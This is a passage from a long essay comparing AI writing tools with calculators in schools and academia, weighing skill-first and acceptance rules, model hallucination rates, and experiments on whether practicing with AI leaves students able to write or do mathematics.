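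Eric Grunwald, who works in English language teaching at MIT, thinks second-language writers have the most to lose. He reports in *The Temptations and Risks Posed to Multilingual Communicators Posed By Generative AI* (2026) that MIT recommended a basic writing course to more than 40 new graduate students, but only five had taken it. He suspects that the others are relying on AI, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial. He worries that these students will never learn the basics that would let them express their own ideas without it.

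In their 2023 survey, Amano and colleagues found no extra writing time among non-native English speakers later in their careers. These researchers may have caught up through years of slow, irritating practice. If so, a tool that removes the practice might also prevent others from catching up. Alternatively, the researchers who found English hardest may have left science, and the tool might have kept them in it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, which lead to opposite advice.

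### The skill-first rule

*Don't Ban AI; Teach It* (2025), an article in the student newspaper YU Observer, draws a rule from the history of calculators, that students should learn a skill before using a tool for it, and applies it to essays. Students would learn to organize their thoughts and develop an argument, then use AI to help them write. Most parents and teachers wanted a similar rule for calculators in 1979, though the CAN schools, which gave calculators to six-year-olds, seem to have managed without one.

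The strictest version of the rule would let students use AI only for tasks they can already do well. Its supporters argue that a teacher assigns an essay on *Macbeth* to make the student do the thinking it requires, not because anyone needs the essay. If a chatbot does the thinking, the teacher still gets an essay but the student misses the practice. By this reasoning, the test for any use of AI is whether the student would have learned something by doing that part alone.

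This test would forbid some uses of AI that schools now treat as harmless. Many school policies let students brainstorm with a chatbot or ask it to edit, as long as they write the text themselves. But students also learn by thinking of ideas and fixing their own sentences.

If rules on AI writing tools followed the calculator's path, the tools a student could use would depend on what the student was still learning, and would change from one course to the next. A student who has mastered arithmetic gains almost nothing from doing long multiplication by hand in an algebra lesson, so a calculator is fine there, but the student should not use software that does the algebra. An engineering student who has mastered both arithmetic and algebra could use either tool.

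Others draw the line by age or stage of development. *The Machine That Thinks for Students* introduces a policy brief for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, that proposes schools base their AI rules on what pupils at each stage still need to do for themselves. The James G. Martin Center's *A Via Media on AI* applies the idea to universities, arguing that AI is a powerful tool only for students who can already read, write and think critically.

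Supporters of acceptance reply that graduates will use AI at work, so students may as well learn with it now. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity answers that employers are already finding a novice with AI much less valuable than this argument assumes, though perhaps competent enough to get the work done. Employers also usually want the report itself, while a teacher wants the student to learn to write one.

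A better objection is that AI can teach much as a tutor would, by criticizing a weak draft, explaining a mistake or arguing the other side. Skill-first supporters doubt that students working alone will use it this way. A beginner doesn't know what to ask, so the chatbot polishes the work and the beginner accepts the changes. Using it as a critic also takes more effort than asking for an answer, and most students have other work to do.

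A software course at MIT provides some evidence for this. *LLMs are not calculators* (Jackson, 2025), a personal memo by another Daniel Jackson, who teaches at MIT, reports that the staff gave students the criteria they would be graded on and suggested that they have a language model check their projects against them. Very few did. In one assignment, the staff also warned students against highly automated coding tools, but almost 80% seem to have used them, breaking the software framework they were meant to build on. The memo covers only one course, and Jackson wrote it before he had analyzed the results. The Michigan class suggests that students will do the harder thing when the teacher makes it part of the assignment, but then they are no longer using the tool independently.

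### Ardito's table of learning goals

Both sides need to decide which skills students should still have on their own. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, by the Manchester mathematics lecturer Ardito (2023), offers a starting point. It sorts learning goals into three groups according to what teachers did with them after calculators arrived, and proposes a matching treatment for language models. The table below gives the main examples.

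| What to do with the goal | Calculators | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, reduce or change | Logarithms from tables, geometric constructions by hand, manual arithmetic | Memory-based tests, factual recall, emphasis on style and spelling, comprehension and critical analysis |
| Adapt, integrate or fortify | Solving polynomial equations, harder exercises that calculators cannot do, exercises that require skilled calculator use | Traditional essays, creative writing, writing together with a language model |
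| Keep, and test in controlled conditions | Fundamental arithmetic, calculus, non-calculator papers | Critical thinking, developing an argument, problem solving, in-person assessments |

Ardito says that mathematics lecturers who want to know what students can do without a calculator test them in a room without one, rather than running software on their homework to guess whether they used one. He would handle language models the same way, with supervised tests for the skills in the bottom row and free use elsewhere.

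This isn't quite a skill-first rule, because Ardito sorts goals by whether they still matter, not by whether a particular student has reached them. A first-year student could use AI for an essay one afternoon and sit a supervised test of argument the next morning. Ardito also wants universities to build AI fully into their courses. A skill-first supporter could accept his bottom row but would want students to reach those goals before they get the tool.

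The column for language models is also harder to apply than the column for calculators. A teacher can separate looking up a logarithm from solving an equation, and can test one without the other. In the language model column, "comprehension and critical analysis" is in the top row, among the goals to remove, reduce or change, while "critical thinking and argument development" is in the bottom row. Someone writing an essay does all of these at once, often in the same sentence.

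### A history essay and a literature review

Suppose a first-year history student has to write 2,000 words on why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, Britain's taxes on imported grain, in 1846. Suppose also that a doctoral student in ecology has to review 150 papers on how drought affects soil fungi. She grew up speaking Japanese and is writing in English. The two views lead to roughly these rules.

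| Use of a language model | Essay, acceptance | Essay, skill-first | Review, acceptance | Review, skill-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | Yes | Only if he can do it well himself | Yes | Only if she can do it well herself |
| Criticize a draft | Yes, with a log | No | Yes | Once she can revise well alone |
| Draft prose from notes | Yes, if he can defend it | No | Yes, with disclosure | Routine passages only |
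| Summarize sources | Yes, if he checks them | No | Yes, if she checks them | Not the papers she must learn to assess |

Under an acceptance rule modeled on the Michigan class, the history student would start with his own view, perhaps that a long campaign by manufacturers forced the repeal. He could then ask a chatbot for the best objection to it. The chatbot might reply that the campaign had been running since 1838, and that Parliament acted only after the Irish potato crop failed in 1845. He would check the dates, decide whether to change his argument, and write down why. The teacher would grade the log along with the essay.

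Under the skill-first rule, he would have to think of that objection himself or lose marks for missing it. A first-year history course is supposed to teach students to weigh one cause against another, and he hasn't learned to do that yet. He could still use software to format his footnotes. His tutor could check that the work was his by meeting him while he was writing it and asking why he had chosen one cause over the other. Ardito recommends such meetings for essays and dissertations, but would also let students use AI.

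The views differ less over the doctoral student's prose than over her reading. She has presumably written many essays, so a skill-first supporter might let a model draft her account of which databases she searched. But if she has never reviewed a field before, deciding which of the 150 papers are sound and how they fit together is the skill she is there to learn, and a summary would make many of those decisions for her. An acceptance supporter would let her use summaries and hold her responsible for any mistakes. She might finish weeks earlier but would have read fewer papers closely.

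The strict rule gives its strangest result with the Japanese student's English. A fluent native speaker may have a model tidy her sentences because she could have done it herself. The Japanese student needs the help more, but she may not use the model because she can't yet do the work as well. A skill-first supporter can avoid this by asking whether the degree is meant to teach English prose. If it isn't, correcting her English is like doing long multiplication in an engineering problem, and she may leave it to the model. Grunwald would say that it is, because a scientist who cannot put a complex idea into her own words will go on depending on the tool. Her supervisor would have to decide, and supervisors will disagree.

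### A goal to replace composition

Supporters of calculators could say that pupils would spend the time saved on long division solving more problems. Supporters of accepting AI writing tools need to say what students would do with the time saved on essays. The goal has to be one that students can reach without first learning to compose, or schools will still have to teach composition.

Brookings' *AI has rendered traditional writing skills obsolete. Education needs to adapt* (2025), a commentary by a teacher of undergraduate writing at UCLA, gives the most definite answer. It argues that most people will write practical documents, such as progress reports and cover letters, which AI can produce with a little supervision. Schools should therefore teach students to evaluate writing for flow, organization, clarity and coherence, so they can improve what AI gives them. It argues that people can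 do this without writing well themselves, just as someone who can't play the piano can tell a good pianist from a bad one.

The piano comparison works for some kinds of writing. A person may well see that a cover letter is clumsy and ask for another version. But a listener who can tell that a performance is bad may not know what went wrong, and an editor needs to know. The history student would also have to notice when a smooth paragraph about the Corn Laws left out the potato failure. That takes knowledge of the period, which he was supposed to gain partly by writing the essay.

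Brookings accepts the argument that unassisted writing has real mental benefits, but predicts that it will not "win the day" against AI's efficiency. It quotes an 1866 book on penmanship, which claimed that handwriting used "all the higher powers of the mind", and observes that people took up keyboards anyway because they gained more than they lost. But people could choose AI even if students would be better off without it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that scholars of writing and cognition, who are rarely hostile to AI, value unassisted composition because it is difficult. In their research, this effort builds working memory and the ability to plan.

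The commentary also makes an exception for people in writing-intensive professions, including academics, lawyers and reporters, who will still need to write well themselves. So even this strong case for acceptance does not cover the doctoral student. It is also hard to apply to the history student, who at 18 may not know whether he will become a lawyer.

Jackson of Maine proposes a different goal, which is knowing when to trust AI, when to challenge it and when to ignore it. His sample assignment asks students to analyze a real problem with any tools they like, document what they did, criticize the AI's suggestions and defend their conclusions. This skill is worthwhile and a teacher could grade it, but a student could ask a chatbot to write the criticism too. Ardito warned in 2023 that language models can do reflective tasks, so asking students to show their work would not keep AI out.

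To find out whether the student has this judgment, a teacher would have to question him in person. Menard, in *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It*, supports AI in lessons but thinks the best evidence for it is what students can explain "once the screen is closed". Under this version of acceptance, schools would lift the ban on AI in homework but still test students without it.

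### Knowing when someone has learned to write

A teacher can find out in ten minutes whether a child knows the multiplication tables. There are about a hundred facts, each with one right answer, and a child who knows them at ten will need no others at twenty. Writing has no such fixed set of facts to test. A history student may write a clear account of a football match but a confused one of the Corn Laws, because the second requires him to handle evidence he barely understands.

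In *Training writing skills*, Kellogg (2008) describes writing as a skill that typically takes more than two decades to develop. Beginners tell the reader what they know. Adult writers use writing to rework what they know, and professionals also consider how readers are likely to interpret the text. If students could use AI only after they had "learned to write", and that meant reaching the professional stage, hardly any would qualify.

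A lower standard would still exclude most students. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fostering Budding Writers* cites a 2012 report on a national assessment in which only 27% of American eighth graders and 27% of twelfth graders wrote well-developed, organized and correct essays, even with spell checkers and other word-processing tools. A school that required this standard for AI use in twelfth grade would keep AI from nearly three-quarters of those students.

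Supporters of the rule can reply that a teacher doesn't have to test writing as a whole and can test one part at a time, such as whether a ninth grader can write a sound paragraph. But even if the student can, the teacher still has to ask whether more practice would help, and with paragraphs it usually would. An adult learns nothing from multiplying 27 by 6 for the thousandth time, but a writer's thousandth paragraph may contain an idea the writer has never had to explain before. Applied honestly to writing, the strict rule would therefore allow much less help than people would expect from the comparison with calculators.

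Schools could also set a rough cutoff and accept that it will be wrong for some students. The Common Core tests did this by allowing calculators from grade 6, whether or not each child had mastered arithmetic. A university could keep AI out of first-year writing courses and allow it afterward. Such a rule would be easy to understand, but it would make good writers wait a year unnecessarily and let weak writers use AI before they were ready.

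Testing writing is harder than testing arithmetic was, whichever line a school chooses. Students can do sums or write a page or two under supervision in class, but they cannot research and write a ten-page paper there. The long paper is the assignment that requires them to find sources, sustain an argument and revise it over several weeks. Ardito's meetings with a tutor would help, but they take staff time, which he hopes AI can free by speeding up administrative work.

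## The case that a language model is not like a calculator

A ten-page paper is harder to supervise than a page of sums, and critics of the calculator precedent argue that the tools differ as much as the assignments do. They list many differences, but a difference matters here only if it would change the rule that a school or journal should adopt, and some of them would not.

### Four ways to work with a machine

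Lodge, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued in *It’s not like a calculator* that calculators are not a suitable model for how students will use generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material. They thought no single metaphor was enough, and sorted the possible relationships between a student and a machine along two dimensions. One runs from individual work to collaboration, and the other from offloading work to extending what the student can do, as Glessmer explains in *Currently reading Lodge et al. (2023)*.

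| | Offloading | Extending |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Cognitive offloading, as with a calculator or written notes | Extended mind, as when a phone becomes part of someone's memory |
| Collaborative | Co-regulation of learning, in which the student and an adaptive program both steer the student's work | Hybrid learning, in which AI supplies some of the social side of learning |

The typology counts less against the comparison than the paper's title suggests. Calculators fall into one of its four categories, and so do some uses of a language model. If a student has a chatbot alphabetize her references, she is offloading a chore, and a school could treat that like using a calculator for long division in an algebra lesson. But the typology counts against a single rule for "AI", because the same student might spend the next hour arguing with the chatbot about her thesis, which belongs in a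 different category.

Students can lose something even when they use a calculator. Glessmer recalls the books in which people wrote down phone numbers, most of which they then never memorized, and suggests that students learn important skills such as the multiplication tables before offloading them to a tool. According to Belshaw's summary in *The "U-shaped curve" of cognitive offloading to AI tools*, Lodge and Loble (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* that offloading is not harmful in itself, and that what matters is how students use the mental capacity it frees. Supporters of calculators made much the same argument about the time saved on arithmetic.

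### Rodriguez Louro's five differences

*Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) lists five ways calculators differ from generative AI. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro wrote it in reply to a speaker at a panel on AI in education who asked, "What's the big deal? Generative AI is like a calculator." She argues that calculators do not hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) or try to persuade anyone. They pose no fundamental ethical dilemmas, do not undermine people's autonomy, and have no social or linguistic bias. They also do one kind of work, whereas chatbots are "everything machines" that can edit a novel, write code and act as a therapist in one sitting.

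The ethical dilemmas she raises are about how companies build and run AI. Workers in Kenya sifted through traumatizing material for a dollar or two an hour to make ChatGPT, and a data-labeling company found cheap labor in Venezuela during that country's financial crisis. Data centers need new power plants and compete with people for water in some very dry places, and the industry's demand for copper and lithium drives mining on the lands of the Atacameños in Chile.

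These are reasons for or against using AI at all. If the treatment of the Kenyan workers makes it wrong to use ChatGPT, it is also wrong for a teacher writing a quiz and for a graduate who learned to write long ago. The workers' treatment therefore can't help a school decide whether first-year students should write alone before they get help. It does matter when a school considers buying a chatbot for everyone or requiring students to use one, because students who object can't opt out of a requirement.

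Rodriguez Louro's point about autonomy is mostly about life outside school. She fears an "autocomplete for life" that offers to decide what people eat, where they travel and when they kiss their dates. She also writes that generative AI erodes independent reasoning. That would matter a good deal in a classroom, but only tests of students' skills can show how much it happens.

Chatbots are "everything machines", which affects who can make the rules. Mathematics teachers could decide whether to allow calculators in their own exams without asking the history department, because a calculator was little use in a history essay. A chatbot is useful in both subjects. If the computer science department requires students to have one, those who also take history will have it when they write their history essays. Each course can still set its own rule, but it has to say which tasks the rule covers, because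 students can no longer infer that from what the tool can do.

### Catching a wrong answer

Rodriguez Louro's example of reliability is 888 ÷ 8, for which every calculator gives 111. Some early models were less dependable and showed 34.99999999 instead of 35. A machine that keeps only ten digits stores 35 ÷ 9 as 3.888888888, and nine times that is slightly less than 35. But the error was tiny and the same every time, and anyone who knew the reason could ignore it.

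Older calculators were less reliable. At the 1974 Rockwell symposium, whose proceedings the Mathematics Council of the Alberta Teachers' Association reprinted, Jack Kavanagh of Loyola University described a trial of mechanical calculators with 125 junior high students who had been getting low grades in mathematics. In the second quarter of the school year, students using the machines learned significantly more than a comparison group, but in the third quarter the comparison group did better. Kavanagh attributed the reversal to the calculators, which had begun to jam, often leaving students with wrong answers or no machine to use. He had not tested this explanation, but it suggests that a tool's reliability can determine whether it helps people learn.

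Estimation will catch large keying errors on a modern calculator. The Scottish committee's example was 19.35 × 21.77. Both numbers are close to 20, so the answer must be near 400, and it is about 421. A pupil who leaves out the first decimal point will get about 42,125, which is obviously wrong. The check takes a few seconds and works equally well for the price of carpet and the area of a field.

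Many people don't check a calculator's answer, however. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, programmed an on-screen calculator to give false answers and watched for signs of suspicion, such as a student overriding the answer or redoing the sum. In one version, the calculator added 15% to the true answer. CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much* gives the example of a grandmother born in 1942, whose age in 1994 came out as 60 instead of 52. Only about one in five of the 120 students who took that test noticed anything wrong.

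Some students missed larger errors too. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* reports that 47% were not suspicious when told that a woman born in 1945 was 114 years old in 1994. Offering a reward for good performance made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious. *Undergraduates’ Uncritical Calculator Usage Is Mitigated By Concrete Problem Presentation* (LaCour, Martis and Davis, 2019), a conference abstract from the same line of research, reports that students did better if they had stronger number skills or if the problem was concrete.

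Rodriguez Louro writes that calculators did not challenge people's ability to think critically. That seems too favorable to calculators, given these results. The real difference is that calculator users have an easy, general way to check an answer if they want to.

A student can check a calculator's answer by rounding the numbers and estimating, but has no similar way to check a paragraph. Suppose a chatbot tells a history student that Prime Minister Robert Peel repealed the Corn Laws with the support of most of his own party. The sentence is grammatical and sounds likely, since prime ministers usually do have their party's support, but it is false. Most Conservative members of Parliament voted against Peel, and he needed the opposition's votes. To catch the error, the student has to know this already or suspect the sentence enough to look it up.

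A student can check a date or a reference in a minute, but may need a good knowledge of the period to tell whether a paragraph has left out the main cause of an event. The student was supposed to get that knowledge from the assignment.

This difference should change a school's rule. A pupil who uses a calculator needs a feeling for numbers, which a teacher can develop once for use in every later topic. A pupil who takes facts or arguments from a language model needs to know each new subject before he can use them safely. The difference matters less for a journal. An author usually knows her own field, so the journal can fairly hold her responsible for everything in the manuscript, including invented references.

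### How often models guess

The risk also depends on the model. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered in part or declined to answer.

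Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) report widely separated results for leading models in late 2026.

| Model | Developer | Date of result | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
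| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. Out of 100 questions on this test, Gemini 4 Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong, and mostly declines to answer the other 50. Claude Opus 5.5, judging by its overall score, gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. A student who wanted help with the Corn Laws could reasonably prefer Opus for its additional correct answers or Argon for its much smaller number of false ones.

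The figures also change quickly and sometimes get worse. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more often.

Exam boards dealt with differences between calculators by approving particular models. A school could do the same with chatbots and choose one that seldom guesses. But chatbots change so often that the school would have to review its list every few months, whereas the TI-84 has barely changed since 2004. Students would also still need to check the answers, because even the model that guesses least is occasionally wrong and they can't tell when.

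The test measures recall, so its relevance depends on what the writer asks the model to do. In 2023, Simon Willison advised people to supply the facts themselves and use the model to work on the language. A doctoral student who pastes in her own paragraph and asks for shorter sentences should still check that the meaning hasn't changed, but she can do this herself because she knows what she meant.

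### Who chooses the steps

Better models may eventually make guessing a minor problem, but critics would still object to how much of the task the tool takes over.

Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and a student has to find the original price. Many people would add 20% to $80 and get $96. The right method is to divide $80 by 0.8, which gives $100. A calculator will do either calculation correctly, so a student who chooses the wrong one still gets the wrong answer. A language model can read the problem, choose the method and explain it, even if the student doesn't understand the question.

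The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner distinguishes offloading from outsourcing. Someone who offloads still does the thinking but uses a tool for part of the work, while someone who outsources receives the result of thinking done by the system. A calculator, he writes, "executes operations you specify", while AI determines which operations to perform, what is relevant and how to arrange the ideas.

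Kirschner's distinction is useful, but it separates uses of a tool more clearly than it separates the tools themselves. A writer who asks a model to cut a sentence to twenty words has specified the operation, while one who asks for an essay on the Corn Laws has left the interpretation of the question, the argument, the evidence and the wording to the model. Some calculators also do more than carry out a step the user has chosen, as exam boards found when calculators with symbolic algebra arrived.

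*Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing* (Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing what learners hand to a language model when they write a text that draws on several sources. One measures how much they use the model, and the other records which mental activities they hand over. The two could give different pictures of the same class. A student who asks for a synonym twenty times uses the model far more often than one who asks once for a thesis and three supporting arguments, but the second student has handed over more of the assignment.

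A school rule that limits the amount of AI use would catch a student who looks for synonyms but miss one who has the AI choose a thesis. The rule therefore needs to name the decisions that students must make themselves, such as choosing the thesis or weighing the sources. Journals have less reason to care who thought of a sentence, though someone must still be able to defend the choices behind the paper.

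### Whether writing is thinking

Advocates of AI in schools say that it can "break through the paperwork" of reading and writing and leave students free for the big questions. Everill, who teaches writing at Princeton, traces the phrase to newspaper coverage of calculators, in which Chicago science teachers hoped that students who were weak in mathematics could "concentrate on the science rather than the arithmetic". She doubts that it applies to AI. The calculator debate set basic skills against higher-order thinking, whereas she describes the AI debate as one between using technology "to get around thinking" and the view that "writing is existential".

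The idea behind her second phrase is that people often do not know what they think until they try to write it down. The history student might have three facts in his notes: manufacturers had campaigned for repeal since 1838, the Irish potato crop failed in 1845, and Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. To turn these into a sentence, he has to connect them. He could write that Parliament acted *because* the crop failed, that it acted *after* the crop failed, or that the failure gave Peel an excuse to do what the campaign had already persuaded him to do. These are different claims, and it is harder to avoid choosing between them in a sentence than in a list of notes.

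If a language model drafts a paragraph from a student's notes, it will supply a connection between the points in them. The student may find the connection reasonable and accept it without noticing that the points could have been connected differently. Drafting from notes can therefore take over some of the student's reasoning, even though it sounds like a modest use of AI.

Research on writing tools gives this argument partial support. *Writing as extended mind* (Overstreet, 2022) draws on the theory that people think partly through their tools and surroundings. The theory rejects the "input-output sandwich" model of the mind, in which an inner executive does all the thinking between input and output. If the theory is right, writers do some of their thinking on the page, and changing their tools can change what they think. But it gives no reason to prefer a notebook or keyboard to a language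 model, which on this view could also become part of how someone thinks.

The idea that a basic skill is part of thinking is also not new. Max Bell, who moderated the Rockwell symposium and promoted calculators there, told the audience, "I think computing is part of thinking." He saw no contradiction between that belief and his support for calculators, and people who favored calculators mostly went on to ask which sums still needed a person's attention.

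Supporters of AI writing assistance can make a similar reply about prose. Much academic writing records decisions the author made earlier. The doctoral student has already chosen her databases, search terms and range of years, and the paragraph reporting them follows a standard pattern. She is unlikely to discover a new idea about soil fungi while writing it. The same is true of many equipment descriptions and of the third summary of a paper, cut to fit another word limit.

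The reply is mostly right about those passages. But a researcher might notice, when she writes out her search method, that she can't explain why she left out papers from before 2000. And a passage that is routine for her may be new to an undergraduate, who learns what a method is partly by having to describe one. So a journal can be fairly relaxed about who drafts a methods section, but a teacher has to consider whether a particular student still has something to decide when writing a given passage.

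### Standard English and similar essays

Rodriguez Louro, a linguist, writes that chatbots handle mainstream English well but often change, mislabel or drop the forms of other varieties, because their training data reflect centuries of unequal power. She gives no measurements in the article, but the mechanism is plausible. A model produces likely wording, which usually means the forms that are common in its training text. For example, it may replace an Indian writer's "prepone", an ordinary word in India for moving a meeting to an earlier time, with something an American would say.

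Calculators don't raise this problem, since 111 is the same number in Delhi and in Boston. How a school or journal should respond to it depends on what the institution already demands. A journal that sends manuscripts back until the English is standard will get standard English whether a colleague, a paid editor or a model supplies it. AI makes it easier for the author to conform but doesn't change the journal's preference. At such a journal, the remedy is for editors to stop asking for changes that do not affect the meaning. A teacher who wants to hear how students express themselves has a reason to restrict even grammar correction, which most other arguments treat as the safest use of AI.

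Language models may also make students' essays more alike. A teacher wants every pupil to get the same answer when dividing 888 by 8, but if their essays on the Corn Laws were similar, she would learn little about what each of them thinks, and the class would have less to argue about.

How similar the essays become probably depends on which part of the work students give to a model. If they all ask the same model for a thesis, many may get much the same one, whereas asking it to fix their commas can leave their arguments as different as before. A teacher would have to compare the whole class's work to notice the similarity, because it wouldn't be visible in any single essay and no student would have done anything that looked wrong. Having students write down their own view before they consult the model, as the Michigan class did for other reasons, would protect the variety of their opinions,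 though not of their prose.

### The tools people remember

Everill's main objection is that people who cite the calculator have picked a technology that schools kept. She warns of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted. A tool's survival does not show that it was the best one available. She cites the economist Dominique Foray, who argued in 1997 that a technology can owe its success to a sequence of choices "driven by chance and trivial circumstances".

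At the Rockwell symposium, Bell reminded the teachers of some of the forgotten cases they had lived through: films, closed-circuit television, teaching machines, programmed learning and language laboratories. Each was supposed to revolutionize their work. Joy Rogers, a psychologist at Loyola, said that fifteen years earlier any application for federal money that mentioned a language laboratory would have succeeded. By 1974 the signs on the laboratory doors had mildew on them. She told her listeners that they would probably find the tapes if they looked in their school's storeroom on Monday morning.

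Anyone who argued in 1960 that schools always come round to new technology would have been wrong about the language laboratory. The calculator's success alone therefore can't establish that accepting the next tool is wise. This doesn't mean that schools should reject chatbots. One important difference is that schools had to buy language laboratories and could stop using them, while students have chatbots at home whatever the school decides, as they had calculators in 1976.

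Rogers also offered a test for whether a teaching aid would last. It should be cheap and sturdy enough for children to use freely, the learner should control it, and it should do things the learner wants done. Chatbots easily meet all three criteria. But Rogers assumed that children with calculators would want to explore numbers. A student with an essay due in the morning may just want the essay done, so meeting the third criterion doesn't show that the student will learn anything.

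Everill also argues that the calculator succeeded in schools partly because it stayed limited, as the TI-84 did. She cites John Egsgard, who as president of the NCTM argued in 1977 that people could not get what they wanted from a calculator without knowing the basics. If so, students with calculators still needed to be taught the basics. A chatbot, however, can write an essay about the Corn Laws for a student who knows nothing about them. Everill notes that companies are pushing such tools into homework while the technology is still changing. When she searched an app store for mathematics games for her children, she found countless AI programs for doing their homework.

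Schools could look for a writing tool that marks unclear sentences but will not rewrite them, much as test makers built a calculator into the exam and switched it off for some questions. Such a tool would work in a supervised room. At home, the student could open an unrestricted chatbot in another window, a problem that makers of graphing calculators never had to solve for an exam.

### Which likenesses count

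Defenders of the comparison can accept most of these differences and keep their argument, because two things need to be alike only in the ways that bear on the conclusion. Bell made a similar point in 1974, when he introduced Kavanagh's trial of mechanical calculators. He told the audience that the trial was an analogous experience in one sense but irrelevant in another, because mechanical calculators had flaws that electronic ones did not.

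The reply defends well the prediction that schools will come to accept AI writing assistance. That prediction rests on the tools being cheap for students, useful outside school and hard to ban, which can all be true even if a language model is biased, tends to guess and uses a lot of electricity. Everill's forgotten technologies weaken the prediction a little, but students never carried most of them.

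Some critics object to the comparison's effect on people who hear it. Romero accepted that metaphors are useful if nobody stretches them too far, but feared that people would repeat this one until they stopped questioning it. Rodriguez Louro thinks the comparison suits the companies that sell AI, since "a neutral tool needs no accountability". Both may be right about this effect, but a teacher who knows the history could equally cite calculators in favor of restrictions, such as a calculator-free section of an exam.

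The recommendation that schools *should* accept AI writing tools is easier to challenge, because it assumes that language models share whatever made calculators harmless. In the experiments that found little or no loss of skill in written arithmetic, pupils with calculators generally still had to work out which sum to do, and their teachers went on teaching arithmetic. A student who has a model correct her spelling is in a fairly similar position, but one who has it choose her argument is not, so calculator studies cannot show what will happen to that student's writing.

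## Does writing with AI leave students able to write?

In the 1970s, some researchers took away pupils' calculators before testing their arithmetic. Others have now done the same with language models in mathematics, programming and several kinds of writing. In some of these studies, people who had practiced with AI did worse on their own afterward, and in others they did better.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish high school

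One of the best-known experiments was about mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how nearly 1,000 high school students worked on practice problems with and without AI. One group had a chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, another had a tutor instructed to give hints and hold back the answer, and the rest had no AI. Both tools were built on GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students were in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms at a large school in Turkey and had four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023.

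During practice, the plain chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that the tutor group did no better than the students who had practiced alone.

These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group had averaged 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 on the exam, and the tutor group about 91 and 40. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both AI groups were doing well. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned.

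### Cover letters

A student who copies the solution to an equation may learn nothing about solving the next one. Writing shows more of how it works, so people might learn from watching AI improve a draft. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three large experiments with adults recruited online.

In the first, 2,238 people edited a bad cover letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and making the text easy to read. Some practiced on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote it using the same principles. Others practiced alone or not at all. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

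The people who had practiced with AI wrote better letters than those who had practiced alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. A day later the gap was 0.41. The AI group had also worked less, typing about a quarter as much during practice. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practicing alone would teach more.

Practicing alone was a weak comparison, however, because people who did it were no better the next day than people who had not practiced at all. The practice lasted only about four minutes, so we can infer little from this about a semester of essays with a teacher's comments.

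In the second experiment, nearly 3,000 people wrote a letter by themselves and revised it the next day with the AI tool, with Google, or with comments and a rewrite from a professional editor. When they wrote a new letter without help, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the group helped by editors. But readers who compared pairs of letters were equally likely to offer an interview to either group.

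The scores measured how closely a letter followed the five principles, and the AI tool followed them more closely than the editors did. That gave its users an advantage on this test that might not carry over to other writing. GPT-4o scored the letters, though human raters broadly agreed with its scores.

In the last experiment, some people could read a letter that the AI had revised but could not edit it. They learned as much as those who practiced with the tool. People seem to have learned from seeing the example, and a teacher could presumably have handed out a good letter from a textbook instead. AI's advantage is that it can produce an example from each student's own draft within seconds.

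This looks like the opposite of McNamara's experiment, in which children who saw a calculator's answer before trying a multiplication remembered less. But a reader can see which sentences an editor cut from a letter, while no one can tell from the number 63 how it was calculated. For much the same reason, Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would extend to mathematics or programming. It may not extend to a history essay either, because a student who reads a finished paragraph about the Corn Laws can see how it is organized, but not which causes the writer considered and rejected.

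### *Your Brain on ChatGPT* and its critics

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion from a much smaller sample in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They had 54 participants write essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used a language model, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. The language model group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

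Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the language model wrote without it and those who had worked alone used it. The former AI users showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted this as under-engagement and suggested that AI users build up a "cognitive debt".

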